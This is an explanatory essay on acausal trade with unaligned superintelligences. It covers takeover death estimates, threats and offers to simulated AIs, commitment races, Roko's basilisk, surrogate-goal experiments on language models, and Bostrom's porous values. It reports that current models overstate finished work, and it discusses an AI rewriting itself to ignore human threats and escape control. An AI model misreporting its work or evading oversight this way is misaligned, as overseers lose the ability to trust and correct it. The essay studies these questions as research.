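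By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt agreed that plain kindness was more likely than insurance to save humanity. If kindness was not enough, he guessed there was a 35% chance that the insurance would make a difference. Assuming Soares's more pessimistic view of humanity's prospects, he put that chance at 20%.

### Whether the survivors would want to pay

Survivors might own enough to pay and still prefer to spend it on something else. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, have a particular reason to refuse. At the break-even price, the survivors give up as much as the AI does, weighted by measure. If the AI gives up only a planet, they lose the chance to fill one planet with happy people in order to save another. If it gives up a year, they pay the equivalent of three galaxies to save one planet's population, when they could support vastly more people by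 keeping the galaxies.

Soares had raised a stronger version of this objection. He guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people enjoy themselves more in company. The trade would then be bad even if the payment reached the AI at no extra cost. Habryka wondered why survivors who wanted the Earth to continue wouldn't just recreate it in their own territory, which would be much easier than paying a distant AI to preserve the original.

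Matolcsi accepts that the trade looks bad to a total utilitarian. He wants it because he also cares about his friends and their children, and would save them even if a larger number of other people could exist instead. He compares his moral views to a parliament in which the common-sense members hold far more than one seat in a hundred million, and thinks they should control at least that share of the budget. The trade doesn't require everyone to agree, as long as people in the future can spend their own shares as they like. Whether they would still want to spend them on the trade after a million years of safety is a separate problem.

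He was annoyed by people who warn that AI will kill everyone's children but would not commit even a billionth of humanity's future resources to preventing it. He thought they should admit that they care mainly about what becomes of the universe. Habryka answered that losing humanity's whole future would be far worse than the deaths of a few billion people, and that most people would agree. Habryka's argument is a good reason to put prevention first, but it doesn't show that nobody would commit resources to a rescue, and a small minority with enough resources could carry one out alone.

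### Selling brain scans to aliens

An AI that expected to meet aliens could scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans to sell. The aliens could inspect the scans, give the AI something it wanted in exchange, and revive the people if they chose. This would be ordinary trade, so an AI that followed causal decision theory could agree to it, and nobody would have to predict a mind in another branch.

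Soares thinks such a sale is more likely to determine what happens to people after a takeover than any payment from distant survivors. But the AI would have to expect to meet a buyer who wanted humans more than anything else it could get for the same price. If the scans cost a trillionth of the universe-shard and the AI saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sale, the buyer would have to pay at least a billionth of the shard for the AI to break even.

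The buyers would also decide what to do with the people they saved. Soares notes that humans who say they would rescue doomed aliens rarely add "but only if they would have done the same for us". This suggests that the humans would act out of kindness, whereas alien buyers might have motives that humans would find much less welcome. He therefore expects a future controlled by aliens to be strange rather than pleasant. Even well-meaning buyers might give people a form of freedom that changed many of them so much that they were no longer the same people.

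The possibility of selling scans could make the AI less likely to spare anyone. If buyers paid as much for scans as for a living civilisation, the AI could keep the scans and turn the Earth into a factory. Buyers who wanted people to stay alive on Earth would have to pay extra, and the AI would have to foresee this before it met them.

### Deaths that no later payment would prevent

In his notes, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive to die if unaligned AIs take over, and he gives a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years of the takeover. He counts people as dead if the AIs scan their brains without their consent, unless they would accept this on reflection.

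| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that actively want to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't kill everyone |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

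Payments from elsewhere would mainly prevent deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because somebody would reward them. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it keeps people alive. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would have a much stronger motive and be willing to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it, which would make the outcome somewhat better.

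A reader of the notes was much less hopeful and gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little. The reader assigned 1% to the AIs' own preferences, 1% to trade with humans in other branches, and 5–10% to trade of either kind with aliens. The reader argued that if humans had lost here, they had probably lost almost everywhere, and the few survivors would have very little to offer.

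A payment large enough to cover a year's delay would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. If releasing a deadly virus would raise an AI's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, then by holding back it would give up a thousandth of what it hoped to gain. That is 100,000 times Matolcsi's upper bound on the loss from a year's delay. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the presence of several rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from a pandemic. However, an AI might kill fewer people because it still needed human allies. Greenblatt's figures suggest that even if payments prevented every death from industrial expansion, the takeover would still kill about a quarter of the population on average.

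Timing also makes a bargain harder. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt pointed out that an AI would give up the most by sparing people during the takeover and immediately afterwards, when it might not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations would do. Those civilisations would know this and could conclude that nothing they offered would affect its early decisions. He thought the AI might still be influenced if humans clearly committed to compensating it, since it would not have to work out the offer. But for people to avoid dying, civilisations in other branches or on other planets would have to make similar commitments.

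## Threats, and why an AI might refuse to be moved by them

Survivors could offer an AI planets in return for sparing people, but they might not own enough. A threat seems to need fewer resources, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Nelson's promise to switch off any simulated AI that destroyed its humans was closer to a threat than to an offer. But an AI that follows logical decision theory (LDT) might accept offers and ignore threats, so it matters whether a scheme is an offer or a threat.

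### Telling an offer from a threat

Suppose a man plays loud music every night and says he will stop if his neighbour pays him. If he plays it because he loves it, paying him to stop is an ordinary trade. If he dislikes the music and plays it only in the hope of payment, he is extorting money. The noise, the words and the price may be the same in both cases. The difference is that the music lover would carry on if he knew the neighbour would never pay, whereas the extortionist would stop.

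The baseline is what would happen if the other party had no hope of influencing the target. An offer adds an option that the target prefers to the baseline, while a threat leaves the target worse off than the baseline whatever it chooses. A contributor to the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* defines blackmail similarly, as a choice between two options that are both worse for the victim than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer.

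By this test, a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is not making a threat. Repossession gets the bank its money back, so the bank would do it even if it did not expect to change the owner's behaviour. An owner who ignored everything that sounded like a threat would ignore the bank's warning too, and would lose the house.

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets to a merciful AI passes the test easily. If humans had no hope of influencing AIs, they would have no reason to run the simulations or give the planets away. A paperclip maximiser would gain planets by accepting the offer. If it declined, it would lose only simulated paperclips, which are worthless to it.

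Making disobedient AIs suffer is clearly a threat, because humans would gain nothing from the suffering itself. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi rejects this approach mainly on moral grounds. He thinks it is wrong to deliberately give another agent what it least wants, even if that agent has no feelings.

Shutting down disobedient AIs is harder to classify. A paperclip maximiser doesn't mind if a simulated copy stops running, but an AI that wants to survive does. In the earlier example, such an AI had at most a 97.5% chance of survival. If nobody had planned any simulations, it could have kept power and been certain to survive. The plan looks like a threat because it leaves the AI worse off whatever it does.

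However, a simulated AI would never have existed without the plan, and even a 25% chance of survival may be better than never existing. Matolcsi expects most AIs to be glad the simulated versions exist. Whether a survival-minded AI would agree depends on whether it values the existence of extra copies or only wants to be confident of its own future. Simulators could avoid the problem by offering rewards and never shutting down any AI.

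### The case for ignoring threats

Soares considers an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, which ranges from 0 to 1. Its makers plan to run a vast number of copies of it in the few futures where they survive, and to hold the reward at 0 for any copy that betrays them. The AI would then seem almost certain to be one of these copies, so it would seem to do better by obeying.

An LDT agent would compare policies instead. If its policy is to give in, its makers have a reason to create the copies, which in Soares's example get an average reward of 0.5. If it never gives in, they have no such reason, so there will probably be only one AI, with a reward of 1. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though obeying looks better once the threat is real. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the everyday version of this argument, which is that giving in encourages other people to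 extort you, whereas a successful trade gives nobody a reason to harm you.

The AI's makers might insist that they would punish it anyway. Soares replies that they would have to establish whether the AI gives in to threats, see that it definitely doesn't, and then still spend resources on punishing it. If they defend the threat by saying that it might work, they are admitting that they would make the threat only for its effect, so an AI that refuses to give in removes their reason to punish it.

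A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can't use this defence and will give in to any threat that seems real enough, as in Schwarz's blackmail case.

### Threateners who punish regardless

Some threateners might punish refusal even when they know that it achieves nothing, perhaps because they evolved to be vengeful. A simple model, invented here as an illustration, shows how many of them it would take to make refusal a bad policy. Let s be the share of potential threateners who are stubborn in this way. The others make threats only against agents that give in. Suppose the target can't tell them apart, loses D each time it gives in, and loses H each time someone punishes it. If it always gives in, every potential threatener takes D. If it always refuses, only the stubborn ones trouble it. Refusing is better when

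s × H < D

If the demand is for one planet and the punishment is as bad as losing ten, the target should refuse as long as fewer than 10% of potential threateners are stubborn. If the punishment is as bad as losing a million planets, the target should refuse only if fewer than one in a million are. So refusing can be right even when some threateners are stubborn, but it isn't always right.

Soares accepts that an LDT agent could in principle give in to such people if doing so would never encourage anyone else to become like them, but he expects that it would. If stubbornness worked, other traders would damage their own minds to become stubborn and then hide the traces. In the model, giving in would make s grow. A superintelligence might tell sincere fanatics from these imitators, but Soares thinks it would use that insight to manipulate the humans. He is less sure what it would do about a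 species that punished out of inherited instinct, though he suspects that many imitators would claim to have such an instinct.

Readers of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discussed the same problem using boulders. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder that rolls into the road, even though the driver's policy has no effect on the boulder. Agents who want something therefore have a reason to look like boulders. Samin answers that an LDT agent swerves for a boulder unless someone sent it, or became it, to make the agent swerve. This policy is sensible, but the agent has to know how the boulder got there. It is also still informal. When one commenter asked for a version of LDT from which these results could be derived mathematically, another recalled hearing Yudkowsky call that an open problem.

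### An AI that makes itself deaf to threats

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter objected that a rogue AI could defeat Nelson's plan by changing itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. Anyone who simulated the AI would find that it had already done this, so threatening it would be pointless. The humans therefore couldn't commit themselves first, as they had hoped, because the AI would do so inside their simulation.

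One reply was that humans might intend to punish the AI whether or not it had changed itself to ignore threats, and that an AI that foresaw this might choose to stay responsive to them. Another commenter calculated when that would be the better choice. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of achieving its goal if it turns the Earth into computing machinery and a 95% chance if it leaves the Earth alone. If it ignores threats, it will always convert the Earth and will succeed only if its world is real, so its chance of success is 0.99 × n, where n is the probability that its world is real. If it stays responsive and spares the Earth, its chance is 95% whether or not its world is real. Ignoring threats is therefore better only if n is above about 96%, so an AI that saw a 10% chance of being simulated would stay responsive.

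The calculation answers the objection only if the humans really would punish an AI that ignored their threats. Another reply was that the objection holds only if every AI makes itself ignore threats from everyone, including irrational agents, and every simulation designed to influence an AI counts as a threat. The second condition is doubtful because a simulation can offer rewards. An AI that refused to think about simulators would escape Nelson's penalty, but it would also miss Matolcsi's reward of ten planets.

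### Commitment races

A threatener and its target each want to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could end in disaster for both. He describes agents who care only about the consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to back down, and back down themselves when someone else has credibly committed first.

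The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. In Samin's version, if one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. If they crash, both lose 100. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would get 2 on average.

Now suppose each driver can lock her steering wheel before finding out whether the other has locked his. Let q be the chance that the other driver locks his wheel. If she locks hers, she expects 5 × (1 − q) − 100 × q. If she waits, she will swerve if his is locked and otherwise agree to toss the coin, so she expects 2 × (1 − q) − q. Locking is better if q is below about 3%. If each driver thinks the other has only a 1% chance of locking, each expects 3.95 from locking and 1.97 from waiting, so both lock and each loses 100.

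Kokotajlo describes two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rebuild themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above a certain mathematical standard of fairness as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different standard. When they meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully, and neither can back out of a war.

Among minds that never meet, whether an agent commits first depends on how much it has worked out about the others beforehand, not on when it commits. An agent that predicts a distant rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought very much. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

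Samin doubts that intelligent agents would get into such races, because they could give in just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable. If one driver has locked the wheel, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The driver who locked the wheel then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 available from the coin toss. The other driver expects to lose about 4, which is much better than a certain crash. The idea comes from a story by Yudkowsky in which children divide sweets. Similarly, someone offered $4 out of $10 can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the person who tried to keep $6 expects slightly less than the $5 from an even split.

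This policy deters a driver who knows about it before locking the wheel. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that the other driver may have locked it already, expecting most people to give in. The target refuses to let its policy depend on the threatener's to avoid being exploited, and the threatener can refuse for the same reason. If both are updateless, each ignores what it could learn about the other's demands, and they face the original game again. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks arguments like Samin's are not enough to establish this.

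A more confident post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that a superintelligence could resist distant influence by committing itself before it simulated the other party. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method could stop a small clash between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

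*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, still treats such clashes as a danger. In its example, two AIs each program a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. An AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands were incompatible, but its rival would then have a reason to demand more.

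### Extortion of those who are willing to trade

A civilisation can trade with distant minds only if it cares about what happens in places it will never see, and changes its behaviour according to what it predicts those minds will do. Extortion works only on a victim with the same two traits. For example, a distant AI might threaten to create suffering people unless humanity's successors filled some of their planets with paperclips. Successors who cared only about their own region of space could ignore the threat, but they would also have no reason to use resources to save people in another branch.

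An AI that shared human values could be especially vulnerable to threats, because it would care about many things that others could damage. Kokotajlo imagines such an AI getting into fights with other value systems across the multiverse, and its makers wishing they had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

A firm policy of refusing threats might protect a civilisation, but only if the civilisation could recognise threats and had chosen the policy wisely. Kokotajlo advises against rushing into such commitments. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't be made binding.

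This argument is stronger against some promises than others. People who promise ten planets to any AI that spares its makers know roughly how much they might have to give up. A general promise to honour whatever deal an earlier self would have accepted is much riskier, because it could cover demands nobody has imagined. People who want to keep Matolcsi's plan available could therefore make the narrow promise without committing to a whole decision theory.

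### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of acausal extortion is Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who proposed it in 2010. In this scenario, a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. The prospect of punishment is supposed to make them help now. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon (2023) reports that about once a month the site's moderators hear from a new user worried about this or something similar.

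The standard version of the threat has several weaknesses. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing people uses resources and can't change what they did. It would have a reason to punish them only if their behaviour had depended on an accurate prediction of its policy, and people today can't predict a superintelligence's policy in anything like the necessary detail. If people ignore such threats, the superintelligence also gains nothing by being the type of AI that makes them.

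Many superintelligences with conflicting demands are also possible, and helping to create one makes the others less likely. A worried commenter replied that these possibilities need not cancel out exactly, because an AI that punishes people for not helping seems more likely than one that punishes them for obeying the first. That may be true, but a slight imbalance between two guesses doesn't make anyone's behaviour depend on what a real AI would do, and giving in would only make the threat more worthwhile.

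### Limiting the harm from threats

Even agents that reject most threats might sometimes have one carried out against them. Some standard rules for dividing gains make this problem worse by rewarding the ability to do harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes rules that base each side's share on a hypothetical contest in which both try to maximise their own utility minus the other's. Suppose two AIs can share 100 planets if they agree and gain nothing if they don't. Each would normally get 50. If one of them acquires a weapon that could destroy 40 planets the other already owns, one such rule, the CoCo value, gives it 70 of the 100, even if it never fires the weapon.

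Another approach leaves the bargaining alone and makes failure less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one such method in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a surrogate goal in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Bob, a businessman who lets an AI make decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

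Alice has to believe that the AI really cares about the burned money. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann argues that if she thinks it is a trick, she will threaten Bob's business as before. The AI will then respond as it would have without the new goal, so Bob is no worse off. A threatener beyond the cosmic horizon would have to predict the new goal without seeing it, which makes the method less dependable there.

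Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language models with 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted the models to give in equally often to both. Simply telling the models to adopt the new goal worked badly. Additional training matched the responses most closely. Another procedure did almost as well. In it, the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh conversation that never mentioned surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the models given additional training. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and each model could only give in or refuse.

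Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another is to agree on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two agents bargain over the values of a successor. Their demands are incompatible, and one of them will respond by triggering a doomsday device. They could keep the same demands but agree in advance that, if the talks fail, both will try to seize power without using such devices. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when agents would choose such changes for themselves. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, they can guarantee that none of them ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others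 demanded.

Such safety measures can also encourage recklessness, since an agent that expects a failed negotiation to do little damage may demand more. Its rival might then refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an earlier decision could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

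## Building an AI that friendly distant minds could cheaply influence

An unaligned AI might want nothing that distant minds could give it. For example, a paperclip maximiser that valued only the paperclips it made itself would gain nothing from a trade with another branch. Humans might be able to prevent this while they still have some control over what the AI wants. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposes giving an AI a small extra goal that distant superintelligences could satisfy using almost none of their resources. Satisfying it would give them some influence over the AI, which the friendly ones could use to protect people.

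Bostrom presents this as a fallback. He would prefer an AI that carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody knew how to program that. His "Hail Mary" approach, named after a long, desperate pass in American football, would make the AI follow the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours. In a forum discussion of *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, one reader found the name confusing because the approach aims at a likely small win rather than an unlikely big one.

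### Copying aliens or asking them

In the original version, the AI would build copies of whatever it believed alien superintelligences were building. It could not see these structures, so it would have to approximate them, and its programmers would have to define what counts as a close approximation. To us, a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the large person's size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rate the cylinder as the closer match. The programmers would also need to express space, time and matter in code.

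In a second version, the AI follows the aliens' advice. The AI imagines a message appearing in front of an alien superintelligence, describing the AI's situation and asking for a program to run. It then runs the program it thinks the alien would have supplied, so nobody has to send a message. A kind alien could supply a program humans couldn't write themselves, such as one that carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

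This avoids the problem of measuring similarity, but the programmers would have to specify how to find superintelligent agents within the AI's model of the world, how to question them, and what it means to say that they "would have" answered. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that it is unclear how to work out a system's values from its physical or computational structure. Asking the alien for a program partly avoids this problem, but the AI would still have to recognise which part of the alien's behaviour was the answer. The alien might also supply a program that served only its own goals. Bostrom suggests combining the advice of many aliens, perhaps by letting the AIs they specify negotiate a joint proposal while securely confined.

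*Superintelligence 21*, an online discussion from early 2015, raised two more objections to this approach. If every civilisation built an AI that took its values from other AIs, none would have any values to pass on. And the most accurate way to predict an alien civilisation might be to simulate its members' minds in full, which could mean creating and harming conscious beings. The commenter who made the second objection would rather aim the AI at a slightly different humanity, one that had taken AI safety seriously and waited a few hundred years before building anything. But someone would have to define that humanity precisely enough for an AI to find it.

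Aliens could also build real beacons for the AI to look for in its model of the world. The aliens would know little about the AI or the people who made it, so they might not be able to help particular individuals on Earth. They might also waste resources competing to build the most beacons.

### Porous values

Bostrom's new idea was to have the AI trade with the aliens. Its makers would give it a desire for at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the universe we can observe. A cookie is a trivial object, such as a particular data file. Our AI could make one here immediately, but only AIs elsewhere could supply the rest. Bostrom calls such a value porous because, like a sponge, it spans a large volume but leaves most of it free for other things.

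An alien superintelligence that predicted this desire could make a cookie using almost no resources. Our AI could predict that it would and do something for the alien in return. If the alien cared about species that create AIs, it might want our AI to look after its makers. The alien wouldn't need to know who they were, because our AI could identify them.

The porous value can be added to whatever else the AI wants. When the main goal has a value of zero or more, Bostrom's formula is

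U = U1(1 + γU2) + εU2

- U is the AI's total utility.
- U1 measures its main goal. This could be humanity's CEV or, if the makers fail, the number of paperclips.
- U2 measures the porous value on a scale from 0 to 1. It could be the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie.
- γ sets the importance of the porous value. If γ is 0.1, going from no cookies to a cookie from every alien AI adds 10% to the value of U1.
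- ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in cookies even when U1 is zero.

If U1 were negative, this formula would make cookies undesirable, so Bostrom replaces the first term with U1(1 + γ − γU2).

U2 multiplies U1 because the main goal may have no upper limit. If the formula added 0.1 × U2 instead, an AI that could make trillions of paperclips would value all the cookies in the multiverse at a tenth of a paperclip. With multiplication, the cookies are worth up to a tenth of all the paperclips it makes.

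### How many galaxies people might get

Bostrom imagines a paperclip maximiser with 10^11 galaxies and a γ of 0.1. No alien AI would make a cookie without a trade, so persuading 1% of them to make one raises U2 by one percentage point. He calculates that the maximiser would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies to achieve this.

Bostrom's own formula gives fewer than 10^9 galaxies. Raising U2 from 0 to 0.01 multiplies U1 by 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.001. If paperclips are proportional to galaxies, the maximiser should give up at most about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10^8. To reach 10^9, γ would have to be about 1 rather than 0.1. Bostrom then makes three pessimistic assumptions, each of which cuts the total by 99%.

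| | Bostrom's figure (galaxies) | From his formula (galaxies) |
|---|---|---|
| The most the AI would give up | 10^9 | 10^8 |
| Alien AIs capture only 1% of this | 10^7 | 10^6 |
| Only 1% of them have any human-friendly values | 10^5 | 10^4 |
| Those values have only 1% of the influence within these AIs | 1,000 | 100 |

A hundred galaxies would still give people an enormous amount to live on, but the correction could matter if the AI had to delay its expansion to keep them alive. On Matolcsi's upper bound, a thousand galaxies would make up for a year's delay, so a hundred would make up for only a tenth of a year.

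The three 1% figures are illustrations, not estimates. They show that a little friendliness could be enough if human values are resource-satiable, but they are not evidence of how much friendliness exists.

### Choosing the cookie

Bostrom lists five requirements for a cookie:

1. A superintelligence can make it cheaply.
2. Humans can easily program an AI to want it.
3. Another civilisation at our level would have trouble discovering the recipe.
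4. Another superintelligence could easily discover it.
5. It is unlikely to appear as a by-product of something else.

The third requirement is meant to make our AI trade with superintelligences rather than with civilisations that make cookies by accident or have little to offer. The AI's makers could relax it by counting only cookies made by superintelligences, if they knew how to define a superintelligence.

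A data file seems suitable because it takes few resources to make and a programmer can describe it without settling any questions about physics. Aliens would have to guess its contents, so Bostrom suggests a fairly obscure Schelling point, an answer that separate parties can converge on without communicating. The aliens wouldn't need to be certain of their guess, because a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10^24) different files, even if each took as many resources as a floppy disk.

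That helps only a little, because a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible versions and a septillion is only about 2^80. The aliens would have to work out nearly the whole file by reasoning and could leave at most about 80 bits to guesswork.

A cookie that only AIs with human-like makers could guess might seem better, since their values are more likely to resemble ours. Bostrom considers using the human genome. AIs made by a species with nearly the same DNA could find the recipe in their makers' cells, while other AIs would have almost no chance of finding it.

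He rejects the idea because it fails in both small and large universes. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody else can find the recipe. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA would also contain a vast number with different DNA, and many of those species would build AIs that wanted cookies based on their own genomes. An advanced AI could then make almost any genome file and expect some young AI to want it, so the genome would no longer limit trade to AIs with similar origins.

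### Stopping the trade from eating itself

The makers must also decide how to count cookies. Suppose U2 is the fraction of all Hubble volumes that contain a cookie. If only one volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence, U2 cannot exceed 10^-200. A maximiser with 10^11 galaxies would then give up at most 10^-190 of a galaxy, far less than an atom, even if every superintelligence made it a cookie.

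Counting the fraction of *superintelligences* that make a cookie solves this, but it rewards them for copying themselves. If there were 100 superintelligences and one made 100 copies of itself, its share would rise from 1% to just over half. The others would have reason to do the same, and together they could waste as many resources as they stood to gain.

Bostrom's remedy is an origin filter, which counts only superintelligences that arose independently of any other, so copies would add nothing. But an AI could still increase its own weight by preventing others from arising, and our AI could raise the fraction by preventing those that wouldn't make cookies, for example by trying to stop new universes from forming. Bostrom therefore suggests also excluding any AI that ours could have affected, including by preventing its existence. This slightly increases the risk that no AI qualifies, in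 which case the porous value would have no effect.

Filters could also favour AIs that are more likely to be friendly. In Bostrom's hypothetical example, AIs modelled on brains tend to be kinder than AIs produced by simulated evolution, so the makers could count only the first type. A filter for "AIs with human-friendly values" would be ideal, but about as hard to program as the values themselves.

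Having too many eligible AIs causes another problem. If there are N of them, each cookie raises U2 by 1/N, so in Bostrom's example it is worth at most 10^10/N galaxies to the maximiser. With a million eligible AIs, an AI could gain up to 10,000 galaxies by making a cookie. As N grows, the reward eventually only matches the resources used to make the cookie, and the trade no longer benefits anyone. To prevent this, the people building our AI could give it a catchment area and have it ignore cookies from outside. Nobody knows how common superintelligences are, so Bostrom would define the area as the nearest N of them instead of a fixed volume.

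There may also be many AIs that want cookies. Distant superintelligences might then make every popular type, and our AI could do nothing in return and still get its cookies, just as the paperclip AI could keep its poor planets if the staple AI made paperclips for everyone. If every AI did nothing in return, nobody would make cookies. Bostrom therefore expects some trade to survive, but possibly very little.

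His answer is an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if someone made it specifically to trade with our AI. One way to define this is to require that there be one more cookie of type K than there would have been if our AI had wanted some other type. The AI would then need a precise account of what distant minds would have done if it had been different, which is close to the unsolved problem in logical decision theory (LDT).

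The clause also undermines the suggestion that aliens could try a septillion recipes. An alien that made one of each would have made type K regardless of our AI's preference, so its cookie would not count. The alien would have to predict our AI's preference in particular.

Bostrom also considers encouraging trade without cookies, by making the AI value things more the earlier they exist. It would then trade with AIs that arose before it. But if the value grew by 1% for each year further back, something built a thousand years earlier would be worth about 21,000 times as much, and the AI could become obsessed with extremely improbable ways of trading with the very early universe. Limiting how much the value could grow would reduce this danger, but it wouldn't stop traders from spending as much to win the trade as they gained from it.

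### Mixing several goals

The formula is an example of what Bostrom calls utility diversification, giving an AI a mixture of goals instead of relying on a single one. If human values need only a small share of the universe, giving them some weight may matter more than keeping other goals out. Bostrom would exclude any goal that might be evil, so that adding a goal would at worst waste some resources.

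One of his examples involves people who value "duck-like" things but don't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If they pick one meaning at random, they have a 50% chance of filling the world with something worthless. An AI that valued both could build things that walked and quacked like ducks fairly well.

Whether a minor goal has any effect depends on how the goals are combined, though. Suppose an AI's utility is 99% paperclips and 1% happy people, with no limit on either, and every galaxy adds the most utility when the AI uses it for paperclips. The AI will then use every galaxy for paperclips, and the 1% weight on happy people will have no effect. A minor goal is much more likely to get some galaxies if the first few add a lot of utility and later ones add little. Bostrom accepts that the case for mixing goals is weaker for values that can never be satisfied,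 such as the total amount of happiness.

### Installing the goal

All of this assumes people can choose an AI's utility function. Developers today train large neural networks and can only partly control the goals these networks end up with. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calls current alignment techniques "blunt instruments" that can't be expected to hit a precise target. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished tasks when they haven't. If developers can't reliably train a model to report honestly on its own work, they probably can't give it an exact desire for files in other Hubble volumes.

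*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can specify a mathematically complete utility function, because no physical computer could evaluate every possibility. This is less damaging to Bostrom's plan than it sounds, because U1 can be whatever the AI ends up wanting and only U2 has to be precise. But an AI with a messy collection of impulses may have no single quantity for γ to multiply.

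Training also depends on feedback, and trainers can never show a model a distant cookie. They could reward it for saying that it wants one, but it might only learn to say so. Bostrom chose a data file because it is much easier to program than a concept like human welfare. The reverse may be true for models trained on human writing, because they already have a good grasp of what "leave people alive and free" means. A developer who could make a model care about a chosen concept might therefore do better to choose that one.

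The formula also doesn't change how the AI makes decisions. An AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would want the distant cookies but give nothing in return, unless it thought the aliens were simulating it. The makers would therefore also need to install evidential decision theory (EDT) or LDT, or hope that training produced one of them. Bostrom does list a generally cooperative outcome from acausal trade as a prerequisite, and adds that a good future might depend on it anyway.

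### Cheap payments from nearby

Several proposals from 2026 also rely on AIs that settle for small payments, but the payments come from their developers. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. If its utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), an offer of about $394 is enough to make cooperation the better choice. An AI that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only if offered nearly the whole universe.

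Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should give AIs nearly everything they want that is cheap to provide, as long as nobody catches them behaving dangerously. It classes goals that distant parties can influence as *hard* to satisfy, because developers have little control over events far away. Porous values are such goals by design. Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences would also make it harder for adversaries to win the AI over, but developers couldn't protect an AI this way if it wanted cookies in other Hubble volumes.

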